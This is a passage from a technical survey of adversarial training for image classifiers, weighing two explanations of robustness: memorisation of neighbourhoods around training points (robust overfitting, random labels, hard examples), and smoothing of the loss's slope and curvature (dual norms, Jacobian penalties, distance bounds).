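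*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) proves convergence in a class of min-max games between neural networks, if the networks are wide enough. It also proves that attacks which optimise the input converge on very wide networks with random parameters, but a network's parameters are no longer random once adversarial training has changed them. *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity* (2026) proposes a faster algorithm for min-max problems whose inner problem is concave and so has no misleading local maxima. Its test on MNIST uses a network of 11,978 parameters and replaces the ball with a finite list of candidates. The theory does not cover even this test, because the network uses ReLU units. The test measures the speed of optimisation and does not check robustness to other alterations. None of these results establishes that PGD training of a deep image network comes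 near the minimum of its objective.

Feng and Paudice also measured sharpness, which is how strongly the loss curves as the parameters change, throughout the training of deep networks. This differs from the curvature of the loss as the input changes, which the smoothing view is based on. Ordinary gradient descent with step size $\eta$ tends to raise the sharpness to about $2/\eta$ and keep it there. In adversarial training, the sharpness first rose and then fell, with oscillations, to well below that level. The pattern appeared across several architectures, datasets and attack methods.

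## The view that the network memorises the neighbourhoods of its training points

If a network mainly memorises the neighbourhoods of its training images, it should resist attacks on those images much better than attacks on new ones. Most of the evidence for this view comes from comparing robustness on training images with robustness on new images.

### Robust overfitting

Long training usually doesn't harm deep networks. An ordinary image classifier can fit its training set perfectly and still hold or improve its accuracy on test images as training continues. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training breaks this pattern. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 against ten-step PGD for 200 epochs (passes through the training set) and tracked its robust accuracy on test images. They divided the learning rate, which sets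 the size of each parameter update, by ten at epochs 100 and 150.

Robust test accuracy jumped shortly after the first learning-rate cut and peaked at 56.8%. It then declined to 48.6% by the end of training, although the loss on attacked training images kept falling. Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting and found it on all four datasets they tried. The table gives test accuracies in per cent for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, at the epoch with the best robust accuracy and at the end of training.

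| Dataset | Radius | Robust, best epoch | Robust, end | Clean, best epoch | Clean, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 89.8 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 63.0 | 49.5 |

On the three smaller datasets, clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell by six to nine points. The memorisation view predicts this, since a network that resists attacks only within the balls around its training images can classify new images well without resisting attacks on them. The ImageNet result fits this view less well, because clean accuracy fell there too. For ImageNet, Rice and colleagues continued training networks that others had published, and their accuracy fluctuated a lot in the last epochs.

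Robust overfitting also appeared under $\ell_2$ attacks, with TRADES and with one-step training. Lowering the learning rate more gradually smoothed the curves but did not remove the decline in robust accuracy. Robust overfitting differs from catastrophic overfitting because robust accuracy falls under the same attack the network trained on, and a stronger attack on the training images would not reveal it.

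The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the parameters from the epoch with the best robust accuracy on images held out of training. With 1,000 held-out images, a smaller network (a ResNet-18) reached 53.1% on the test set, against 53.3% at its true peak. Early stopping also changed the ranking of methods. The inventors of TRADES had reported 56.6% on CIFAR-10, which looked like a clear advance over PGD training. When Rice and colleagues stopped plain PGD training at its best epoch, the same type of network reached 57.7% under the same attack. (Both figures come from picking the best epoch on the test set, so both are slightly optimistic.)

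Standard remedies for overfitting helped less. Cutout, which masks a patch of each training image, left the ResNet-18 at 51.2% at the end of training, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, left it at 50.9%. With penalties on large weights, it ended lower still. Each method either failed to stop the decline or constrained the network so much that it learned less.

Robust overfitting shows that the last part of training fits something specific to the training images. On CIFAR-10, though, robust test accuracy falls by about eight points in that period, while the final gap between robust accuracy on training and test images is around 50 points. Even at its best epoch, a network resists attacks far better on training images than on test images. The memorisation view therefore has to explain the whole gap, not only the late decline.

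### Training on random labels

To find out whether a network can memorise entire balls, Dong and colleagues gave every CIFAR-10 training image a label drawn at random from the ten classes. Such labels contain no general pattern, so a network can fit them only by memorising each image. They then ran adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 and a ten-step attack on WRN-28-10, a large network with 28 layers and ten times the width of the basic design.

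The network trained with TRADES reached almost 100% robust accuracy on the randomly labelled training images. The table compares this with TRADES on the true labels. The "regularised" rows show results for training that also used random crops and flips of the images and a penalty on large weights.

| Training labels | Robust accuracy, training images | Clean accuracy, test images | Robust accuracy, test images |
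|---|---|---|---|
| True | 99.65% | 77.53% | 37.47% |
| True, regularised | 97.28% | 84.26% | 49.16% |
| Random | 99.55% | 9.79% | 0.15% |
| Random, regularised | 69.62% | 9.67% | 0.24% |

Plain PGD training performs much like TRADES on true labels, but it failed to converge on random labels. Larger networks, other optimisers and a one-step attack did not help. Training on random labels converged when the perturbation radius was 1/255 but failed from 2/255 upwards.

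Dong and colleagues traced the failure to unstable gradients. Write $J(\theta)$ for the highest loss in the ball around an image $x$, and $K$ for a constant that limits how fast the parameter gradient of the loss can change as the input moves. For any two settings of the parameters, they proved that

$$\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta_1)-\nabla_\theta J(\theta_2)\| \;\le\; \|\nabla_\theta L(\theta_1,x,y)-\nabla_\theta L(\theta_2,x,y)\| + 2\varepsilon K$$

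If the two settings are almost the same, the first term on the right is close to zero, but $2\varepsilon K$ remains. A tiny update can move the worst point from one side of the ball to the other, which makes the gradient jump. The bound allows such jumps but doesn't prove that they happen, so Dong and colleagues also measured the gradients. For the same images, the gradient directions in successive epochs agreed less under PGD training than under TRADES.

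TRADES avoids the problem because its loss includes the ordinary loss on the unaltered image, which dominates at the start. In the first 25 epochs, accuracy on unaltered training images rose while robust accuracy stayed where it was. The network memorised the images first and extended the stored labels to the balls later. Dong and colleagues reproduced this order in PGD training with the objective

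$$(1-\gamma)\,L(\theta,x,y) + \gamma \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

They raised $\gamma$ gradually from 0 to 1, and training on random labels then converged. At $\gamma = 1$ the clean loss drops out, leaving exactly the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues. So the network can fit random labels throughout the balls around the training points, and the parameters that do so are a good solution to the min-max objective, but plain PGD training could not reach them.

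A network that can memorise need not do so when the labels are true, and the table gives reason to doubt that it only memorises. The network trained on random labels classified about 10% of clean test images correctly, as guessing would, but only 0.15% under attack, so nearly every image it got right by luck had an adversarial example close by. The stored-label classifier of Li and Li would do just as badly under attack on new images if its underlying classifier were an ordinary, undefended one. But the network trained on true labels, with the same method and the same near-perfect robust accuracy on training images, classified 37% of test images correctly under attack, and 49% with regularisation, which pure memorisation cannot explain.

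Dong and colleagues randomised only some of the labels. As they randomised more, the gap between training and test accuracy grew steadily until the network no longer converged. The networks reached their best test accuracy before they fitted the wrong labels, which suggests that a network learns general patterns first and memorises the exceptions later. The curves of Rice and colleagues have a similar shape, even though they used the original labels.

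Experiments with random labels also show a problem with using smoothness as evidence. Dong and colleagues compared networks trained on true and random labels using four measures of complexity. One was the curvature of the loss as the input changes, and two were based on the size of the weights. By these three measures, some networks trained on random labels were simpler than networks trained on true labels, even though they had almost no resistance to attacks on new images. The fourth measure, how little the loss rises when the parameters change slightly, was a more reliable guide to the gap between resistance on training images and on new ones.

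### Why memorising is cheap

Li and Li argue that memorisation takes far less network capacity than real robustness. They rewrite their stored-label classifier as the ordinary, vulnerable classifier $f_{\text{clean}}$ plus one correction for each training image:

$$f(X) = f_{\text{clean}}(X) + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(y_i - f_{\text{clean}}(X)\big)\,\mathbb{1}\{\|X-X_i\|\le\varepsilon\}$$

If no two training balls overlap, then inside the $i$-th ball exactly one switch is on, the two copies of $f_{\text{clean}}$ cancel, and the output is $y_i$. This classifier therefore has zero robust error on the training set, so the training objective does not exclude it.

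A network of ReLU units can come as close to this function as desired. To compute the distance $r$ from the input to one training image, it needs a number of parameters roughly proportional to $D$, the number of coordinates in an image. Two more units then approximate the switch:

$$1-\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(r-\varepsilon)-\mathrm{ReLU}(r-\varepsilon-\tau)}{\tau}$$

This expression equals 1 up to distance $\varepsilon$, falls linearly to 0 at distance $\varepsilon+\tau$, and stays 0 beyond that, where $\tau$ is a small width we choose. With $N$ training images, memorisation takes about $N\times D$ parameters on top of the ordinary classifier, up to constant and logarithmic factors. For CIFAR-10 this is $50{,}000\times3{,}072$, or about 154 million. WRN-28-10 memorised the random labels with only about 36 million parameters, so trained networks evidently can memorise with fewer parameters than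 this construction uses.

True robustness can cost far more. Li and Li proved that, for some data distributions, every ReLU network whose size is below a threshold exponential in $D$ has a robust test error above a fixed constant. This theorem and the one on memorisation share three assumptions:

- The coordinates of the inputs stay within a fixed range.
- The two classes lie more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, which ensures that a perfectly robust classifier exists.
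- A network of moderate size classifies unaltered inputs accurately but remains vulnerable to attack.

Li and Li suggest that this difference in the number of parameters needed may steer adversarial training towards memorisation. The argument has two weak points. The exponential number of parameters applies to the worst distribution that satisfies the assumptions, and nothing shows that natural images resemble it. Gradient descent also doesn't search for the function that needs the fewest parameters, so it won't necessarily find a solution that needs few.

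Their experiments on real images support the argument only in part. They trained networks of depth 34 on CIFAR-10, with widths 1, 2, 5 and 10 times that of the basic design. Robust accuracy on the training images rose with width, from 64.2% to 79.8%, 97.4% and 99.6%. The gap in robust accuracy between training and test images stayed large at first, as the memorisation view would suggest, but gradually shrank in the largest networks. Those networks had the most room for memorising, so we would not expect the gap to shrink if they were only memorising.

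### How training could lead to memorisation

The parameter counts show only that a memorising network can exist. In a second theorem, Li and Li follow gradient descent step by step and prove that it produces such a network on artificial data simple enough to analyse.

Each artificial input consists of several patches, and its label $y$ is +1 or −1. One patch contains the signal, $\alpha y w^*$, where $w^*$ is a fixed direction and $\alpha$ is the strength of the signal. The other patches contain random noise with no component in the direction $w^*$. This is like a photograph in which one patch shows a cat's whiskers and the rest show background. The attacker may change only the signal patch, and only along $w^*$, by slightly less than $\alpha$. This almost erases the signal without reversing it.

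The network has two layers and raises its inner signals to a power $q$. Its score for the correct class is then the sum of two parts, up to constant factors:

$$\text{clean input: } \alpha^q U + V \qquad\qquad \text{attacked input: } (\alpha-\delta)^q U + V$$

Here $U$ measures how strongly the network has learned the signal direction, $V$ measures how well its weights match the noise in this input, and $\delta$ is the size of the attack. The network classifies the input correctly when the score is positive.

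Training goes through three stages.

1. The network learns the signal until $\alpha^q U$ is about 1, which is enough to classify clean inputs.
2. The signal part then almost stops growing. If $\alpha=10$, $\delta=9.5$ and $q=3$, the attack shrinks the signal's contribution from 1 to $0.05^3$, or 0.000125. Strengthening the signal weights would barely lower the loss on attacked inputs, and the clean inputs are already correct.
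3. The network turns to the noise. The attack leaves the noise patches alone, so learning the noise of each training input lowers the loss on its clean and attacked copies alike. $V$ rises to about the size of the original signal part for every training input.

By the end of training, the network classifies all its training inputs correctly under attack because it has memorised their noise. A new input has different noise, so $V$ is small and equally likely to have either sign. Without an attack, the signal outweighs $V$ and accuracy on new inputs is nearly perfect. The attack leaves a signal of only 0.000125, which is too small to outweigh $V$, so the robust error on new inputs is at least about one half.

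This result provides a mechanism for memorisation, which the parameter counts do not. A small robust classifier exists for this data, since a linear rule that uses only the direction $w^*$ would be correct under every allowed attack. The network has ample capacity for this rule but does not learn it because of how training proceeds.

However, the artificial setting favours memorisation in several ways. A real attacker can change every pixel, including those that hold the memorised noise. The theorem also requires some weight on the clean loss, as in the training of Goodfellow and colleagues, so it does not cover pure PGD training. In the accompanying simulation, the network reached 100% robust accuracy on its 20 training inputs. On test inputs, its clean accuracy was 98.5% and its robust accuracy was 17.5%. But the signal strength and the attack radius were both 10, so the attacker could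 erase the signal, and no classifier could have done better than guessing on the attacked test inputs.

Li and Li also looked for signs of memorisation in networks trained on real images. For each image, they searched the surrounding ball for the point where the loss changes most steeply with the input. Around training images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, the steepest slope was low for balls up to the training radius and rose sharply for larger ones. Any network trained for that radius might show this, since training does not constrain the loss farther out. The comparison with test images is stronger evidence, because as CIFAR-10 training went on, the steepest slope within the training radius fell around training images but rose around test images.

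They connect this slope to the gap in resistance with an upper bound. Up to a constant, the robust loss on new inputs exceeds the robust loss on training inputs by at most

$$N^{-\frac{1}{D+2}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\xi\|\le\varepsilon}\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\xi,y)\|\Big]$$

The expectation is the average steepest slope around images in general, including those outside the training set. For CIFAR-10 the factor in front of it is about 0.996, so the bound depends very little on the number of training images and heavily on the slope around unseen images. An upper bound cannot prove that a steep slope causes the gap, but Li and Li observed that the slope and the gap grew together during training.

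### Hard images

Memorisation may affect some images more than others. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* ranks the CIFAR-10 training images by how often networks misclassify them during training. A network could reach 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images when they were in its training set, but its robust accuracy on them was 0% when they were left out. A network trained without the 5,000 easiest images still resisted attacks on many of them.

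The ranking itself explains some of this contrast. Images that networks often misclassify during training are likely to do badly when a network has never trained on them. The experiments that change the training set are stronger evidence:

| Training set | Clean test accuracy | Robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 images | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
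| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |
| Only the 10,000 easiest | 61.63% | 39.56% |
| Only the 10,000 hardest | 19.92% | 8.68% |

Removing a fifth of the data raised robust accuracy by about one and a half points, but only if it was the hardest fifth. Adversarial training on the hardest 10,000 images alone produced a network that did worse under attack than random guessing. The same images were still useful for ordinary training, which gave 77.6% clean accuracy, almost the same as the 78.5% from the easiest ones. In another run, giving the 5,000 hardest images random labels barely changed robust test accuracy. What the network learned from the correct labels of those images therefore did little to help it resist attacks on new ones.

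A small calculation shows why an attack makes hard images so much harder. With the logistic loss, an example influences the parameters in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class (the size of the input also matters, but is ignored here). The value of $1-p$ is 0.27 for a hard example with a margin of 1 and 0.007 for an easy one with a margin of 5. If an attack lowers both margins by 0.5, these values rise to 0.38 and 0.011. The hard example gains 0.11 and the easy one only 0.004, so the difference widens from 0.26 to 0.37.

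The timing of changes in accuracy links the hardest training images to robust overfitting. After the learning rate was cut at epoch 100, robust accuracy began to rise on the 10,000 hardest training images and to fall on test images. Accuracy on the easiest training images stayed level. The rise and the fall were both larger when the network trained with a larger perturbation radius.

Dong and colleagues had earlier given a similar explanation of robust overfitting, based on the labels. The training loss is lowest when the network is fully confident in the correct class at every attacked point, including points around images that already lie close to the decision boundary. They argued that full confidence is unreasonable for such images and that the network can reach it only by memorising. In support, they found that robust overfitting did not occur when the radius was small. Images also ranked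 similarly by loss in two networks trained from different random starting points (the rank correlation was 0.85, where 1 would mean the same order). The difficulty therefore comes mostly from the images and not from a particular network. Among the hardest images, they found some that are difficult to recognise and some whose labels may be wrong.

Their remedy was to stop the network from becoming overconfident. For each training image they kept a running average of the network's predictions from earlier epochs, $\hat p$, and penalised predictions that departed from it:

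$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\Big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)+w\,\|f_\theta(x+\delta)-\hat p\|^2\Big]$$

Here $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. When a ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 with plain PGD, its accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 47.7% at the best epoch to 41.8% at the last. With the penalty, it fell only from 50.6% to 49.6%. The penalty therefore also raised accuracy at the best epoch, a gain that early stopping alone would not have given.

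Dong and colleagues removed most of the decline while still using cross-entropy in the attack. The attacker's use of cross-entropy instead of classification error, which Robey and colleagues blame for robust overfitting, therefore cannot be the only cause.

*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* uses label smoothing, which trains the network towards less than full confidence in the correct class. Smoothing only the labels of hard images raised robust accuracy about as much as removing those images did, and reduced clean accuracy less. Smoothing the labels of easy images lowered robust accuracy. The paper therefore proposes smoothing each label in proportion to the difficulty of its image. It also proves that robust accuracy falls as hard examples are added to the training set, but the proofs assume that a hard example has no robust feature and has one feature that resists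 perturbation only during training. This assumption is close to the conclusion, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the proofs.

Those experiments also limit how much memorisation can explain. Removing hard images helped until about 20% of the training set was gone, and removing more lowered robust accuracy. Most CIFAR-10 training images therefore help the network resist adversarial perturbations of new images.

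### Resistance on new images, and how it grows

Adding training data also tests this view. If a network only memorised the balls around its training points, extra images would not protect test images, apart from near-duplicates. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier, and the best robust accuracy of their ResNet-18 rose from 53.3% to 59.8%. None of the other remedies they tried clearly improved on early stopping. Robust accuracy fluctuated widely late in training and averaged 52.9% over the last five epochs, so they still had to choose the right epoch to get the gain.

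This result is consistent with the gap arising from too little data, without any special tendency to memorise. Rice and colleagues cite a 2018 argument by Schmidt and colleagues that learning to be robust requires more data than learning to be accurate. A training set can then be large enough for ordinary classification but too small for robust classification. The two explanations are compatible, since a network without enough data to learn a general rule may memorise the images that its rule doesn't cover.

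Rice and colleagues also trained networks of many widths, and the widest had the best robust test accuracy, both at the best epoch and at the end of training. At every width, robust test accuracy still fell between the best epoch and the last. Extra capacity seems to improve robustness on new images without removing the memorisation that sets in late.

Wu and colleagues narrowed the gap in 2020 with a different method, adversarial weight perturbation. During training, they make the usual change to the image, add a small change to the parameters that raises the loss, and then lower the loss at the altered parameters. This favours solutions where the loss stays low when the parameters shift slightly. Dong and colleagues found this property to be the most reliable guide to the gap in their comparison with random labels.

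Researchers have since trained large networks on millions of generated images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 depends on the size of the network and the amount and quality of the generated data. Their best network reached about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at a radius of 8/255, roughly three points above the previous record. A network that had only memorised the neighbourhoods of its training points would score close to zero on this test.

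Their fitted curves rise slowly and level off at around 90%. They estimated that people would also reach only about 90% on the attacked images, because some alterations within the allowed radius change an image so much that its original label no longer fits. If that estimate is right, no classifier could be expected to close the whole gap between 74% and 100%, and part of the gap is due to neither memorisation nor a lack of data.

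## The view that training penalises slope and curvature

A network that reaches 74% robust accuracy on new images has learned something that holds beyond the balls around its training points. On the smoothing view, adversarial training penalises the slope and curvature of the loss, so the network learns a function whose loss rises slowly as the input moves away from an image.

### The slope term and the dual norm

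Keep the parameters and the label fixed, write $L(x)$ for the loss at an image $x$, and let $g=\nabla_x L$ be its gradient. For a small enough alteration $\delta$, the loss is nearly a straight-line function:

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+g\cdot\delta$$

The attacker controls only the last term. Its largest value in a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ is $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm of the gradient, which is the most that an alteration of size 1 can gain:

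$$\|g\|_*=\max_{\|v\|\le1} g\cdot v,\qquad \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\varepsilon\|g\|_*$$

Averaged over the training images, the right-hand side is the ordinary training loss plus a penalty on slope.

The attacker's norm determines which dual norm appears. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can move every coordinate by the full $\varepsilon$, and the gains add up to $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$, just as the same attacker lowered the margin of a linear classifier by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. An $\ell_2$ attacker does best by moving straight along the gradient, and gains $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$. An $\ell_1$ attacker, whose limit applies to the sum of the absolute changes, does best by putting the whole change into the steepest coordinate, and gains $\varepsilon\|g\|_\infty$, where $\|g\|_\infty$ is the largest slope in absolute value. For $g=(0.3,\,-0.4)$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the three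 gains are 0.07, 0.05 and 0.04.

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, give the best alteration of size 1 for any $\ell_p$ norm. Its coordinates are

$$v_i=\operatorname{sign}(g_i)\,\frac{|g_i|^{p^*-1}}{\|g\|_{p^*}^{\,p^*-1}},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1{p^*}=1$$

For $p=\infty$ we get $p^*=1$, so the exponents become zero and only the signs remain, which is the FGSM step. For $p=2$ the formula gives the gradient divided by its length.

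The choice of attack norm affects which functions training favours. The gradients $(0.5,\,0.5,\,0.5,\,0.5)$ and $(1,\,0,\,0,\,0)$ both have an $\ell_2$ norm of 1, so training against $\ell_2$ attacks penalises them equally. Their $\ell_1$ norms are 2 and 1, so training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks penalises the first more and therefore favours a loss that depends on few input numbers.

### The curvature term

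A better approximation adds the bending of the loss:

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+g\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, whose entries measure how fast the slope in one coordinate changes as another coordinate moves. Let $\nu$ be its largest eigenvalue, the greatest upward curvature in any direction, and suppose $\nu\ge 0$. An $\ell_2$ attacker can then raise the approximate loss by at most $\varepsilon\|g\|_2+\tfrac12\nu\varepsilon^2$, and reaches this limit if the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature.

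In the earlier linear example, with weights $(2,-1)$, input $(1,\,0.5)$ and an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.25, the clean loss is 0.20 and the true worst loss is 0.39. Adding the slope term of 0.14 to the clean loss gives an estimate of 0.34, and adding the curvature term of 0.04 brings it to 0.38. The curvature term matters even for a linear classifier because the logistic loss is itself curved.

The slope term grows in proportion to the radius $\varepsilon$ and the curvature term in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. With slope 1 and curvature 4, the curvature term is a tenth of the slope term at radius 0.05 and equal to it at radius 0.5. How good an approximation slope alone gives therefore depends on the radius.

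*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) argues that slope accounts for most adversarial vulnerability. Training with a penalty on the dual norm of the gradient produced nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability as adversarial training, including training against PGD. Vulnerability also closely tracked the average $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) wrote that slope penalties either had not produced significant robustness on complex datasets or had not been thoroughly tested.

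### When the expansion holds

The scores of a ReLU network are exactly linear in the input as long as no unit switches on or off. The input space therefore splits into many linear regions. If an entire ball fits inside one of them, the scores have no curvature there, and the loss bends only because cross-entropy does. A larger ball crosses into other regions, and the slope jumps at each border. Second derivatives at a single point miss these jumps, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compare gradients a finite distance $h$ apart:

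$$Hz\approx\frac{\nabla L(x+hz)-\nabla L(x)}{h}$$

This measures the bending in direction $z$ at roughly the scale on which an attacker works.

In an ordinary network, the straight-line approximation to the loss fails well within the usual perturbation radius. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked one such network on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 4/255. It classified 38.0% of the images correctly under FGSM, but only 0.2% under twenty-step PGD. If the loss were nearly linear, the single step would have reduced accuracy almost as much as the twenty. After 20 further epochs of training on adversarial examples, the same network classified 61.0% correctly under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD.

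The expansion is thus much more accurate for an adversarially trained network than for one without that training. This weakens it as an account of how training works, because it describes the worst loss poorly at the start, when slope and curvature still have to come down.

### The exact result for support vector machines

For the support vector machine, an older type of classifier, training against an attacker is exactly the same as adding a penalty. A support vector machine is a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-m)$, where $m=y\,(w\cdot x+b)$ is the margin. Its training objective normally includes a penalty on large weights, which people had justified as a way to limit the classifier's complexity.

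Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, derived such a penalty from an attacker instead. Their attacker may alter all $N$ training points but has one budget $c$ for the lot. If no linear classifier gets every training point right, then

$$\min_{w,b}\;\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|\le c}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\big(0,\,1-y_i(w\cdot(x_i-\delta_i)+b)\big)\;=\;\min_{w,b}\Big[c\,\|w\|_*+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(0,\,1-m_i)\Big]$$

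Moving point $i$ by $\delta_i$ lowers its margin by at most $\|\delta_i\|\,\|w\|_*$, so the total loss can rise by at most $c\,\|w\|_*$. The attacker reaches this bound by using the whole budget on one misclassified point. The hinge loss of that point is already positive, so it rises by as much as the margin falls. Such a point exists for any weights because the data are not separable.

In adversarial training, the attacker has a separate ball around every point, and the sum becomes

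$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\big(0,\,1-m_i+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)$$

Three points with margins −0.5, 0.5 and 3, under weights with $\|w\|_*=1$, have hinge losses of 1.5, 0.5 and 0, which total 2.0. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 shared across the points can raise the total to 2.3. If each point has its own ball of radius 0.3, the attacker can raise it to 2.6, because the first two losses both rise and the third stays at zero. Separate balls thus add the penalty once for each point that is near the boundary or on the wrong side of it, and add none for points far on the correct side. Xu and colleagues considered separate balls too pessimistic because they allow the worst disturbance to hit every sample at once. The exact equivalence therefore holds for a weaker attacker than the one in adversarial training.

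In either version, the penalty acts on $w$, which sets the slope of the score at every input, so a linear classifier cannot be shallow near its training points and steep elsewhere. Xu and colleagues could therefore use robustness around the training samples to prove that support vector machines are consistent, meaning that their error on new data approaches the lowest possible as the training set grows. A deep network has no single $w$ that sets its slope everywhere, so its slope at one input does not determine its slope at another.

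### The counterpart in deep networks

For a deep network, the natural replacement for $w$ is the Jacobian $J(x)$. This matrix has a row for each class score and a column for each input number, and its entries give how fast each score changes with each input. Its operator norm is the largest factor by which it can magnify a small alteration:

$$\|J(x)\|_{p,q}=\max_{\|v\|_p=1}\|J(x)\,v\|_q$$

Roth and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on this norm at each training image:

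- The ball around the image lies within one linear region.
- The attacker maximises the change in the scores, $\|z(x+\delta)-z(x)\|_q$, where $z$ is the list of scores.
- The norms $p$ and $q$ are each 1, 2 or ∞.
- The step size of the attack tends to infinity, so that each step keeps only the newest direction.

Within one linear region, the change in the scores is exactly $J\delta$, so its largest possible size is $\varepsilon\|J\|_{p,q}$. The rest of the proof compares the attack with the power method, a standard algorithm for finding the direction that a matrix stretches most. Each attack step multiplies the current alteration by $J$ in the forward pass, multiplies the result by the transpose of $J$ in the backward pass, and then rescales it. Suppose $J$ stretches the first axis by 3 and the second by 2. Without the rescaling, an alteration that starts at $(1,1)$ moves to $(9,4)$ after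 one round, $(81,16)$ after two and $(729,64)$ after three, turning towards the first axis.

One round is often not enough to find this direction. Roth and colleagues give this as the reason that training on one-step attacks does not protect against multi-step attacks.

The conditions exclude the usual form of adversarial training. They require an objective that compares the scores before and after the attack without using the label, which is closer to TRADES than to the cross-entropy objective of Mądry and colleagues. They also require the perturbation ball to lie within a single linear region. This fails at practical radii, although Roth and colleagues found that the Jacobian of an adversarially trained network stays almost constant throughout the ball.

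They also tested the equivalence directly. On CIFAR-10, they penalised the largest stretching factor at the training images and set the penalty's strength so that clean accuracy matched that of an adversarially trained network. The two networks were equally robust to a ten-step attack over a range of radii. Penalising the product of the individual layers' stretching factors instead made the network hardly more robust. This product limits the slope over the whole input space, including regions that contain no images. A good robust classifier is nearly flat within each class and changes steeply between classes, and a global penalty discourages those steep transitions. The smoothing view is therefore best understood as a claim about smoothness near the data.

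### How slope and curvature limit the distance to an adversarial example

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues turned the second-order expansion into a theorem about distance. Consider a classifier with two classes and a correctly classified image $x$. Let $t$ be the loss at which the prediction changes ($\ln 2$ for cross-entropy), and let $c=t-L(x)$ be the loss gap that the attacker has to close. Let $u$ be the direction of greatest curvature, with length 1. Write $D(s)$ for the distance over which a loss that starts with slope $s$ and has curvature $\nu$ rises by $c$:

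$$D(s)=\frac{\sqrt{s^2+2\nu c}-s}{\nu}$$

If the quadratic approximation holds, the $\ell_2$ distance $r$ to the nearest adversarial example satisfies

$$D(\|g\|)\;\le\; r\;\le\; D(|g\cdot u|)$$

Over a distance $r$, the loss rises by at most $\|g\|r+\tfrac12\nu r^2$, and an adversarial example needs a rise of $c$. Setting the two equal and solving for $r$ gives the lower bound. For the upper bound, the attacker moves along $u$ until the loss has risen by $c$.

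With slope 1, a loss gap of 1 and $|g\cdot u|=0.5$, the bounds are as follows. (The gap is a round number for easy arithmetic, since with cross-entropy and two classes it cannot exceed 0.69.)

| Curvature $\nu$ | Lower bound on distance | Upper bound on distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

At zero curvature, the bounds take their limiting values, $c/\|g\|$ and $c/|g\cdot u|$. With the slope unchanged, raising the curvature from 0 to 12 cuts the guaranteed distance to a third of its original value.

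The two bounds coincide when the gradient points along $u$. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured how well the gradient and $u$ align on CIFAR-10 test images, on a scale where 1 is perfect alignment. The average was 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after further training on adversarial examples, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. The bounds are therefore fairly tight for trained networks, to the extent that the quadratic approximation is accurate.

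Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to networks behaving too much like linear functions, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that nearly linear behaviour helps protect against them. Both can be right, because a linear function with a large slope is easy to attack, and upward curvature makes a function with the same slope even easier to attack.

### Why a small slope can mislead

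The same theorem shows that a small slope may give little protection when the curvature is high. With a slope of 0.1, a gap of 1 and no curvature, the nearest adversarial example is at least 10 units away. With a curvature of 12, that lower bound falls to 0.40, only slightly above the 0.33 for a slope ten times as large at the same curvature. Even a slope of exactly zero raises it only to 0.41. The loss is then flat at the image but climbs quickly in some directions. A gradient-based attack starting at the image has almost no gradient to follow, so the network can look robust when it isn't.

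Slope can also shrink without any change in the decision boundary. Multiplying the weights $(2,-1)$ in the linear example by ten leaves every prediction the same, and the boundary is still 0.67 away from the input in straight-line distance. But the margin rises from 1.5 to 15, the network becomes almost certain, and the $\ell_1$ norm of the loss gradient falls from 0.55 to about 0.00001. The curvature at the input is also close to zero. With these values, the theorem's lower bound is about 95 units, far more than the true distance, because the quadratic approximation doesn't hold that far out.

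One way round this is to work with the scores instead of the loss. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, use a first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary between the predicted class $k$ and another class $j$:

$$d\approx\frac{|z_k(x)-z_j(x)|}{\|\nabla_x z_k(x)-\nabla_x z_j(x)\|_2}$$

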